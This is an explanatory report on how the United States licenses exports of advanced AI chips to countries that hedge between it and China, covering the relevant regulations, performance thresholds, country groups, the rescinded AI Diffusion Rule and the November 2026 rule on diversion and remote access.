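# Licensing AI Chip Exports to Countries That Balance Between the United States and China

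## AI chips, export licenses and hedging states

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The United States requires one for many sales of advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, because armed forces can use the same chips. It sells to its closest allies with few formalities and restricts sales to China, its main rival. Some countries keep close ties with both powers, which political scientists call hedging. The main buyers among them are the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Hedging makes licensing awkward because the official who approves a sale has to guess how a government that is deliberately keeping its options open will behave.

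### What the chips do

"AI chip" usually means an AI accelerator, a processor built to do many multiplications at once. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an output, the computer multiplies the input by those weights, layer after layer. To train the network, it repeats this over enormous quantities of data and adjusts the weights a little each time. The multiplications within a layer are mostly independent, so a chip can do them in parallel. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units running together and fast memory to supply them with data.

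Buyers usually want more than one AI chip. Manufacturers mount several in a server, and data centers link the servers so that they can work on a single model. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, estimates that a data center site drawing one gigawatt of power needs roughly 500,000 chips.

AI accelerators are plainly dual-use under US law, which applies the term to items that have both civilian uses and uses in the military, terrorism, law enforcement or weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, announced its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. In its press release, quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), BIS cited weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate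 military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. In a later announcement, BIS described advanced chips as "critical for military advantage".

A licensing officer can learn little about an AI chip's intended use from the chip itself, and so has to judge the buyer. The server that analyzes a hospital's scans can also train a system to pick out targets, with no change to the hardware. Some other dual-use goods give a hint of their purpose. A machine tool, for example, may be far more precise than any civilian factory needs.

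### The law, and how it reaches Taiwan

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, and it is codified in the United States Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019). The Act directs the president to control exports of items under US jurisdiction. It gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to keep lists of controlled items and of foreign persons who pose a threat, to require licenses and attach conditions to them, and to suspend or revoke licenses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and enforces.

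Both sides of the argument over chip sales can cite the Act's statement of policy. It calls for restricting items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. But it allows controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and it states that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items that buyers can easily find elsewhere.

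Most leading accelerators, including those of the American designer Nvidia, come out of factories in Taiwan that belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. US authority over them rests largely on the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in its text of April 2026, sets out two routes by which a foreign-made AI chip falls under the rule:

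- The chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. Chip-design software is the obvious example.
- The chip comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, testing machines included, is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software.

The second route is broad enough to cover chips made in a Taiwanese-owned factory in Taiwan. If the factory depends on a machine derived from American technology, every advanced accelerator it makes can fall under US jurisdiction. The April text covered such chips whatever their destination. This reach lasts only as long as chipmakers need American tools, which is one reason the rule works for advanced accelerators and would work much less well for simple electronics.

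BIS has authority over any item "subject to the EAR," but exporting such an item does not always require a license. BIS's *General Information* notes that only a relatively small share of exports and reexports under the regulations require a license application.

The regulations distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a company ships a server from California to Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends it on to Indonesia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. This applies if the buyer sells the server to another firm in Malaysia or keeps it and puts it to a different use, even if the server stays in the same place.

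Shipping a server of AI chips directly from Taiwan to the UAE counts as a reexport, even if the server has never been in the United States. An item that only passes through a country on its way to a known destination counts as going to that destination, so a stop in Singapore does not change which rules apply.

Renting out a chip's computing power over a network does not fit neatly into any of the three movements, because the customer never receives the chip. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 covers some of these arrangements.

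### What counts as hedging

The word "hedging" comes from finance and farming, where it means taking a second position in case the first one fails. Scholars of international relations disagree about its meaning. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) found that some use it for a posture between siding with a power and siding against it, some for a mixture of economic engagement and fallback security arrangements, and others for a distinct kind of behavior.

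The Malaysian political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, broadly describes hedging as a way of seeking insurance when the stakes are high and the future is very uncertain. A hedging state does three things at once: it actively signals that it is not taking sides, spreads its economic and strategic ties so that no single partner can coerce it, and pursues opposing measures to keep a fallback, deferring to a power on one question and defying it on another. In contrast, a balancing state sides with one power against another, mainly by military means, and a bandwagoning state lines up behind a strong power for profit or safety.

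Kuik adds that governments almost never admit to hedging. They prefer words such as "non-aligned" or "equidistant", partly because announcing a hedge would reveal to a partner that they distrust it. Official statements are therefore a poor guide for licensing decisions.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argue in *Reassessing hedging* that this kind of definition is too broad. If a state trades with China and talks to Washington, and gives up nothing by doing either, they see no reason to call the combination a strategy. They reserve the term "hedging" for signals that leave the great powers unsure how far the state shares their security interests. Kuik counts trade, investment and diplomacy as part of the insurance, while Lim and Cooper require a real sacrifice in security policy, in the form of a trade-off between autonomy and alignment.

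The main chip buyers all have ties in both directions:

| Buyer | A tie to Washington | A tie to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | July 2026: the Commerce Department moved it into a favored country group alongside NATO allies | January 2024: joined BRICS, the group whose founders include China and Russia |
| Saudi Arabia | November 2025: its state-backed AI company Humain won US approval to buy advanced chips | March 2023: restored relations with Iran in a deal that China brokered |
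| India | October 2025: signed a ten-year defense framework with the United States | August 2025: Prime Minister Modi met President Xi in Tianjin at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation |
| Malaysia | October 26, 2025: signed a trade agreement with the United States | October 28, 2025: joined its neighbors in signing an upgraded trade pact with China |
| Singapore | September 2019: renewed US forces' access to its air and naval bases | October 2019: signed an enhanced defense agreement with China |
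| Indonesia | November 2023: agreed a comprehensive strategic partnership with the United States | January 2025: joined BRICS |
| Brazil | July 2019: became a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States | November 2024: signed 37 agreements during President Xi's state visit |

Nearly all of these countries hedge, by Kuik's account. Kuik classes Malaysia and Vietnam as hedgers and Australia as a balancer, and names Brazil and the UAE among the US partners that insist on a middle position. Kuik also finds hedging especially strong in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which includes Singapore and Indonesia. Saudi Arabia can be called a hedger on much the same evidence as the UAE. India is less clear, because Kuik groups it with Australia and Japan as countries doing more to counterbalance China, while other scholars treat it as a standard example of hedging.

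Lim and Cooper would count fewer countries as hedging states. Their article concerns East Asia, so applying their test to the Gulf or Latin America is an inference, but the table suggests what the result might be. Singapore's two defense agreements, a month apart, are the kind of signal they mean. Malaysia's two trade agreements would not count, since a government can sign both without giving up anything in its security policy, and Brazil probably fails the test for a similar reason. The UAE probably passes. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) refers to reported ties between G42, the Emirati state-run AI company, and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and to US intelligence warnings about the country's wider relationship with China.

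For licensing, a buying country's trade with China seems to matter less than whether its government would stop a shipment of servers on its way to a Chinese military supplier. Neither definition covers this directly.

### What US law uses instead

US export law has no "hedging" category. The 2018 Act mentions close allies at one end and countries that support terrorism or are under an arms embargo at the other. It has no term for the states in between, and BIS uses proxies to sort them.

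One proxy is the country group, a list of destinations trusted to a similar degree. Another is the risk of diversion, in which chips reach an unauthorized user or place. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Vietnam and others after seeing Chinese entities use third countries to get restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The November 2026 rule added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, again because of diversion risk. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

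Another proxy is where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that if those headquarters are in China, the company needs a license for these chips wherever it is located.

These proxies group hedging states in ways their diplomacy would not predict. Singapore, which gives US forces access to its bases, is now on the diversion list, and India is not. The UAE moved up to the favored group in July 2026. Alignment still matters when officials use their discretion. BIS justified the UAE's promotion partly by its military partnership with the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Even so, BIS kept a license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE and exempted only approved buyers, including G42 for an initial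 270 days.

### Why the decision is difficult

Chip sales earn money for American companies, and supporters expect them to bring the United States influence too. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. The Middle East Institute welcomed the approvals, predicting that they would tie the Gulf's data centers to American technology and encourage other emerging markets to choose it over Chinese alternatives. Just Security's assessment of the UAE's later promotion was much less favorable, finding no new security commitments from the Emiratis and no visible concession on their relations with China or Russia.

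Refusing a license also carries a risk, because the buyer may go to another supplier. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported in May 2025 that Nvidia and its competitor Advanced Micro Devices had made this argument against the Biden administration's plan to ration chips to more than 100 countries. Both companies had sales at stake. The argument depends on whether China can supply enough chips of adequate quality, which has changed from year to year.

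The US government has most of its leverage before delivery, when it knows least about how the buyer will behave. BIS can revoke a license to stop further shipments, but this does not bring back servers already running in Abu Dhabi. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their owner starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. However, the duty falls on an owner outside the United States, and BIS first has to find out that the use has changed.

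A sale to one of these countries can pass through the following steps:

1. The seller works out whether the chip is subject to the EAR, and whether the chip, the destination, the user or the use calls for a license.
2. If so, the seller looks for a standing exception or an advance approval that covers the buyer.
3. Failing that, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the case with other departments.
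4. The buyer, and sometimes its government, promises who will use the chips, for what, and where they will stay.
5. Where the law provides for it, the executive branch informs Congress.
6. The chips ship, and officials may check that they are where they should be.
7. The owner seeks fresh permission for any later reexport, transfer or remote use that the rules restrict.

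## Which chips and which destinations require a license

Whether an export needs a license depends in most cases on how powerful the chip is and where the buyer is. BIS measures the chip's power with an arithmetic test that has hardly changed since October 2023. It has changed the rules on destinations several times, most recently on November 19, 2026, when it began requiring a license for sales to Malaysia that had long gone ahead without one.

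### The entries for chips and servers

BIS lists the dual-use items it controls on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. Entry 3A090, in the electronics category, covers AI chips. Entry 4A090, in the computers category, covers servers and circuit boards containing those chips. Linked entries cover the related software and technology.

Many servers also encrypt data, which puts them in a different part of the list. BIS therefore added paragraphs marked ".z" to the encryption entries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that "advanced computing items" include items in these paragraphs as well as those in 3A090 and 4A090, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the chip rules by classifying a server as encryption equipment.

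A server falls under 4A090 if at least one chip inside it is powerful enough on its own. The entry sets no limit on the computing power of the whole machine, so a server with only weaker chips is not covered, however many it contains.

The October 2022 rule tested both a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power as its A100 but a slower connection, so it could be exported to China without a license. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection speed and added a measure called performance density, to keep buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). According to Mondaq's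 *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023), BIS also divided the entry in two. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful data center chips, and 3A090.b covers less powerful ones that can still train large AI systems.

### How to calculate the two numbers

Total processing performance (TPP) is based on the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula is:

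TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

The speed is the chip's theoretical peak. Data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the speed they list already includes the factor of 2. Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds for different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A chip can often do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which makes the two products equal. If the products differ, the highest one counts.

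Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. This area excludes memory and dies made with older, flat transistors.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
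| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H200 is the subject of BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia lists the standard server version at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, assuming sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The test uses the speed without sparsity, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. The logic die measures 814 square millimeters.

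- TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = about 19.4

Both numbers are more than three times the 3A090.a thresholds. The older H100 has less memory but the same computing power, so it gets the same scores. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, close to the 758 found by dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP of 15,832. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 36,000.

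The performance density threshold also catches smaller chips that fall below the TPP line. If a manufacturer cut the H200 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 line, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in 3A090.a. The manufacturer would have to cut the H200 into ten pieces to bring each one under 1,600 and out of the entry. Ten small chips are harder to link and cost more to run than one large one.

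Manufacturers can still design chips that fall just below the thresholds. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. That put it 32 points of TPP below one row of 3A090.b and about 0.3 of density below the other. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 anyway. The thresholds are therefore a reliable guide to what BIS controls, but a chip just below them may still need a license.

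3A090 is less strict for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those for home computers, and covers them only if their TPP is at least 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, at roughly 5,300, is still covered.

### How US law follows chips made abroad

The foreign direct product rule brings chips from Taiwanese factories under the EAR. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* (2024) notes that such rules can cover even an item with no American content.

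BIS has extended the rule for AI chips to more destinations in stages. The 2022 version applied to China. In October 2023 BIS extended it to sales worldwide to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. In January 2025 it removed the remaining limits on destination, so the rule applied to every 3A090 chip with the necessary link to American technology, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The November 2026 rule repealed most of the January 2025 changes but kept this one.

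A server sent from Taiwan to an Indian company in Mumbai is subject to the EAR, but the seller normally doesn't need a license from BIS to ship it. Its chips stay under US jurisdiction after they arrive, even if a foreign manufacturer builds them into another board or server (National Law Review, 2026). If the Indian owner later resells the server to a company in Malaysia, or puts it to a use that BIS restricts, the owner may need a license even though the original seller did not.

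### From China to the Gulf

The October 2022 rule required a license for exports to China, including Hong Kong. BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* explained at the time that the rule did not cover Macau because BIS treats it as a separate destination. BIS later extended the requirement to Macau. The rule did not change the requirements for buyers in Riyadh or Singapore unless they were buying for someone in China.

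In October 2023 BIS went from one country to 45 destinations, by Mondaq's list. It did this with lists it already had. The EAR sort the world into Country Groups, and a country can be in several at once. The numbered columns in group D each stand for a different worry:

- D:1: national security
- D:2: nuclear weapons
- D:3: chemical and biological weapons
- D:4: missile technology
- D:5: US arms embargoes

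Group A lists partner countries. Its first four columns show which international export control groups each country belongs to. Columns A:5 and A:6 list countries that qualify for a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, with broader terms for those in A:5.

The 2023 rule required a license for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless it was also in A:5 or A:6. This extended the requirement to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. It did not cover India, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil because they were not in D:1, D:4 or D:5.

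The chip license requirement covered the two largest Gulf buyers because they were in Country Group D:4, which lists countries that raise missile proliferation concerns. Until BIS moved the UAE out of that group in July 2026, the listing also limited sales to the country of items for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers. A D:4 listing has little to do with whether a data center in Abu Dhabi might pass computing power to China. BIS was concerned about diversion when it extended the chip controls, but it used lists that were much older than the problem and left out Malaysia and Singapore.

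### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, though exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Exporters would need a license to send chips in 3A090.a to any destination. For the less powerful chips in 3A090.b, they would still need one only for the destinations set in 2023.

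BIS then used exceptions and national allowances to sort countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could buy with few limits. China and the other arms-embargoed countries could expect a refusal. The well over a hundred countries in between each had a cap on total purchases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) summarizes the bargain BIS intended, in which destinations and companies that accepted certain security measures would get access to large clusters of advanced chips.

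The usual figure for the cap is about 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward the cap.

All seven hedging buyers were in the middle tier, along with Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The October 2023 map had divided the seven, as does the November 2026 map. The rule's basic cap now looks small. The 35,000 Blackwell chips that the Commerce Department authorized for the Emirati company G42 in November 2025 come to about 1.26 billion TPP at the B200's rating, or 1.6 times what the cap would have allowed the whole UAE over three years.

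The caps never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler instructed BIS officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US partners and allies.

Formal repeal took another eighteen months, during which the published regulations did not match BIS's enforcement. In June 2026, section 742.6 of the EAR, published online as eCFR's *Regional stability*, still required a license for sending the strongest chips to "any destination worldwide". According to BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the agency was enforcing that requirement only for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations in the 2023 rule and for companies with headquarters or an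 ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Anyone selling to Malaysia without a license was relying on BIS's guidance, despite the wording of the regulation.

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Either leaving D:4 or joining A:5 would have been enough to exempt the country from the license requirement as BIS was enforcing it. BIS did not want to exempt the UAE completely. As Covington explains, it used the worldwide clause left over from the AI Diffusion Rule to keep requiring licenses for the UAE, except for a list of approved recipients.

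When BIS repealed the clause in November, it stated that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. This is true of the caps, but hard to reconcile with the license requirement for sending the strongest chips to the UAE, which had been based on that rule's text for four months.

### The five countries added in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centers, but it also changes which destinations require a license. BIS withdrew the worldwide requirement and went back to requiring licenses for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the same exclusion for A:5 and A:6. It kept the requirement for the UAE by naming the country separately, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

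BIS says it chose the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. The article attributes much of this to data centers built to rent computing power to Chinese companies, which many in the industry thought was legal, and says some of it was probably due to smuggling. The import ranking does not explain why BIS chose Brazil.

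Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries, provided the exporter files monthly reports. The reports are due on the first business day of the following month. For each transaction the exporter has to identify:

- the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users
- the final destination
- the product, its classification and its TPP
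- the quantity and date

BIS thus gives up the chance to refuse these sales but gets a record of them. It probably reasons that an American parent company has a great deal to lose in American courts. The exemption may also be fairly loose. National Law Review describes it as applying when the ultimate consignee *or* end user is American, whereas the UAE provision requires the consignee *and* all end users to be on the approved list. An American cloud company that receives servers in Malaysia and rents them to local customers seems to qualify, although the separate limits on serving Chinese companies still apply.

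The requirement also affects chip designers in the five countries. A factory often cannot tell what a customer's design is for, so BIS makes it presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a. The November rule removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of the five countries or in D:1, D:4 or D:5. In most such cases, BIS must now have approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that companies with headquarters outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan cannot qualify as "authorized", which rules out Israeli designers as well as Malaysian ones. Those that do not already have approved status face immediate disruption.

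BIS can add more countries to the list of five. It has warned governments that tolerate evasion that they could also face consequences such as import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special license requirements.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule need no new license if they arrive within 30 days, according to A&O Shearman. Some chips may therefore lawfully reach Malaysia without one until December 19, 2026.

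### One rack, four buyers

Suppose a dealer offers the same rack to four companies in early December 2026. The rack holds 32 H200 chips in four servers of eight. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832, so the servers fall under 4A090.a or a matching ".z" paragraph. All four buyers are locally owned, have no Chinese customers, and are not on any US list of restricted or approved companies. The shipment was not already on its way on November 19.

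| Buyer's country | License needed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| India | No | India is not in D:1, D:4 or D:5, and section 742.6 does not name it |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Section 742.6 covers D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia |
| UAE | Yes | Section 742.6 names the UAE, and this buyer is not an approved recipient |
| Malaysia | Yes | Section 742.6 names Malaysia, and this buyer has no US headquarters or parent |

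India's place in A:5, where BIS moved it in 2018, does not affect whether exports to India need a license. The A:5 exclusion matters only for countries that are also in D:1, D:4 or D:5, and India is in none of them. The UAE is now in A:5 and out of D:4, but exports there still need a license because BIS wrote a separate clause for it.

Changing one fact about the buyer can change whether a license is required. If the Indian company had an ultimate parent in Shenzhen, the seller would need a license. If the Malaysian company belonged to Microsoft, the dealer could ship the rack without a license and file a report. Shipping to a Microsoft subsidiary in the UAE would also require no license, because Microsoft is on the list of approved recipients there. Shipping to a Microsoft subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would require one, because the exemption for American companies applies only to the five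 countries added in November. An American cloud company can now send chips more easily to Malaysia, which BIS has singled out as a diversion risk, than to Saudi Arabia.

### What the lists leave out

Of the seven hedging buyers, only India remains outside the destination requirement. India left the D columns as part of a long improvement in relations that had more to do with nuclear and missile technology than with AI, and it has not become known as a route for chips to China as Malaysia and Singapore have. Its position outside the requirement therefore does not mean that BIS has judged it to be firmly on the American side. Turkey and South Africa, which scholars also often describe as hedging, are in neither the 2023 list nor the November additions.

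There is a reasonable case for ignoring diplomatic alignment when deciding which destinations require a license. A country's position between Washington and Beijing is hard to measure and can change with an election, while import figures and smuggling cases are at least evidence about chips. By that standard, the November list is better than the 2023 one because it includes countries based on where the chips seem to be going, even close defense partners like Singapore.

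But the requirement applies regardless of quantity. A university in Kuala Lumpur needs a license for a single H200, while an Indian conglomerate can buy 100,000 without one, as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Only an enormous difference in risk between the two countries would justify this. The AI Diffusion Rule at least based its limits on the number of chips, although its caps also restricted countries that had shown no sign of diverting them.

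A list of countries also gives smugglers and data center developers a reason to move to countries that aren't on it. The 2023 rule covered the Gulf and Vietnam, and the business of supplying Chinese customers grew in countries it left out, such as Malaysia. The rule was probably only part of the reason, since Malaysia and its neighbors are close to China and were already attracting data centers. Still, a reseller who loses access in Malaysia can now look for a locally owned partner in India or the Philippines, where the first sale needs no license and the seller's own checks on the customer are the main safeguard. BIS can respond by designating the new country, but only after it notices chips arriving there.

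## How applications are decided and buyers approved in advance

A Saudi company and a Malaysian company that each want a rack of 32 H200 chips both need a license. BIS expects to approve the Saudi sale unless someone in the government finds a reason to object. It reviews the Malaysian sale without that presumption and considers, among other things, how well Malaysia polices its own exports. An Emirati company may not have to apply if it is on a list that BIS published in July 2026.

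### From purchase order to decision

The seller applies electronically, listing the purchaser, everyone who will handle the goods along the way, the end user, the item, the quantity and the intended use. BIS estimates that the form takes 29.7 minutes to fill in.

For AI chips, the seller must attach an extra document to the application, either a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the text of the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026. The contract may be contingent on BIS granting the license. BIS therefore reviews an actual sale to a particular buyer, and a seller cannot get a license before finding a customer.

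BIS does not decide alone. Under Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Defense looks mainly at military uses, Energy at nuclear ones and State at foreign policy. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees, each more senior than the last:

| Stage | Days allowed | Who decides |
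|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | BIS |
| The departments recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial | 30 | Each department for itself |
| Operating Committee | 14 | Its chair, a Commerce official, after hearing the others |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | Majority vote at assistant secretary level |
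| Export Administration Review Board | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | Majority vote at cabinet level |
| President | 5 to appeal | The president |

The days add up to 90, the limit for deciding an application or sending it to the president. Most cases end long before that.

The procedure favors approval in some small ways. A department that stays silent for 30 days counts as having no objection. Commerce, which also promotes American exports, chairs the first committee, and the chair can overrule the other departments. An official at Defense who wants to stop a sale then has to persuade superiors to appeal. But a department can keep appealing, up to the president.

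A decision can also take longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while BIS waits for the buyer's government to give assurances, for officials to visit the buyer, or for Congress to be notified. If BIS misses a deadline, the seller does not automatically get the license.

In fiscal year 2023, BIS took 38 days on average to process an application, and it denied about 2% of the 37,943 it handled. Those figures cover every kind of dual-use item, and a large order of AI chips for the Gulf could take far longer. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications had stalled amid turmoil at the agency, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024 to write rules, process applications and investigate violations. A delay of a few months matters more for AI chips than for most goods, because Nvidia releases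 a new generation about once a year.

An approval covers only the parties, items and quantities in the license, which usually lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale or a reporting requirement, and the license holder must pass them on in writing to the parties they apply to. If BIS plans to refuse, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a reply. After a refusal, the applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department but has little chance in court, because the 2018 Act exempts most licensing decisions from judicial review.

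This procedure covers individual applications, but the rules behind them can come from elsewhere in the government. BIS's announcement of the November 2026 rule, in its *News and Updates*, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury has no seat on any of the committees above. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Agencies do not usually, in their own press releases, credit others with writing their rules, and BIS may have done so to distance itself somewhat from this one.

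### Three standards of review

The regulations set the presumption officials start with when they review a license application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a specific reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. In case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption.

A&O Shearman and National Law Review set out the standards that apply since November 2026. For a rack of H200 chips, or of the newer Blackwell chips, they work out as follows:

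| Buyer | How BIS treats the sale |
|---|---|
| Company in India | No license needed |
| Company in the UAE on the approved list | No license needed |
| Any other company in the UAE | Presumption of approval |
| Company in Saudi Arabia | Presumption of approval |
| Company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia or Singapore | Case by case |
| Company in China buying H200 chips | Case by case, with extra conditions |
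| Company in China buying Blackwell chips | Presumption of denial |

The buyers outside China in this table are all locally owned and have no large Chinese customers. BIS would apply its standards for China to a buyer with a Chinese parent company, whatever country the buyer is in. A data center that sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs a separate license, which BIS reviews case by case wherever the data center is.

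The presumption of approval, which dates from the October 2023 rule, covers destinations in Country Groups D:1 and D:4 that are not under a US arms embargo. On paper, it also benefits Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The November 2026 rule restored the presumption for these countries and set a new standard for the five countries it added.

For those five countries, including Thailand, officials consider how the sale would affect US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export control system is, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Because the last two factors don't depend on the applicant, a Malaysian bank with a clean record can lose its license, or wait longer for it, because Malaysian customs officers are slow to answer questions from US officials.

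The risk of diversion does not fully explain the contrast, since BIS also cited it when it extended the controls to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2023. Since then, both the evidence from Southeast Asia's chip imports and American policy toward the Gulf seem to have changed. The Trump administration treats the Gulf as a place to build data centers on American technology.

One advantage of the case-by-case standard over the other is that it gives the five governments a way to improve their companies' chances. Singapore should do fairly well because it has had a law on strategic goods since the early 2000s. Malaysia has had one since 2010, while Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive one. The Saudi government has less to gain from tightening its controls, at least under this rule, because its companies already have the more generous standard.

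It is hard to say how much the labels matter in practice. Saudi Arabia and the UAE already had the presumption of approval in 2024, but Bloomberg reported that May that US officials were slowing down large chip licenses for the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. Eighteen months later, under a different president, the US approved large exports to both countries. The label therefore did little to predict the result for the biggest orders. It probably matters more for a hospital or a university, whose application would not reach a cabinet secretary.

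"Case by case" can also mean quite different things. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes the phrase, as the rule applies it to data centers with Chinese customers, to mean that BIS is open to issuing licenses, but notes that the rule leaves open which factors BIS will consider. The rule for selling H200 chips to China is much more specific. BIS moved those sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, and the seller has to show that:

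- the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers
- the Chinese buyer has procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security

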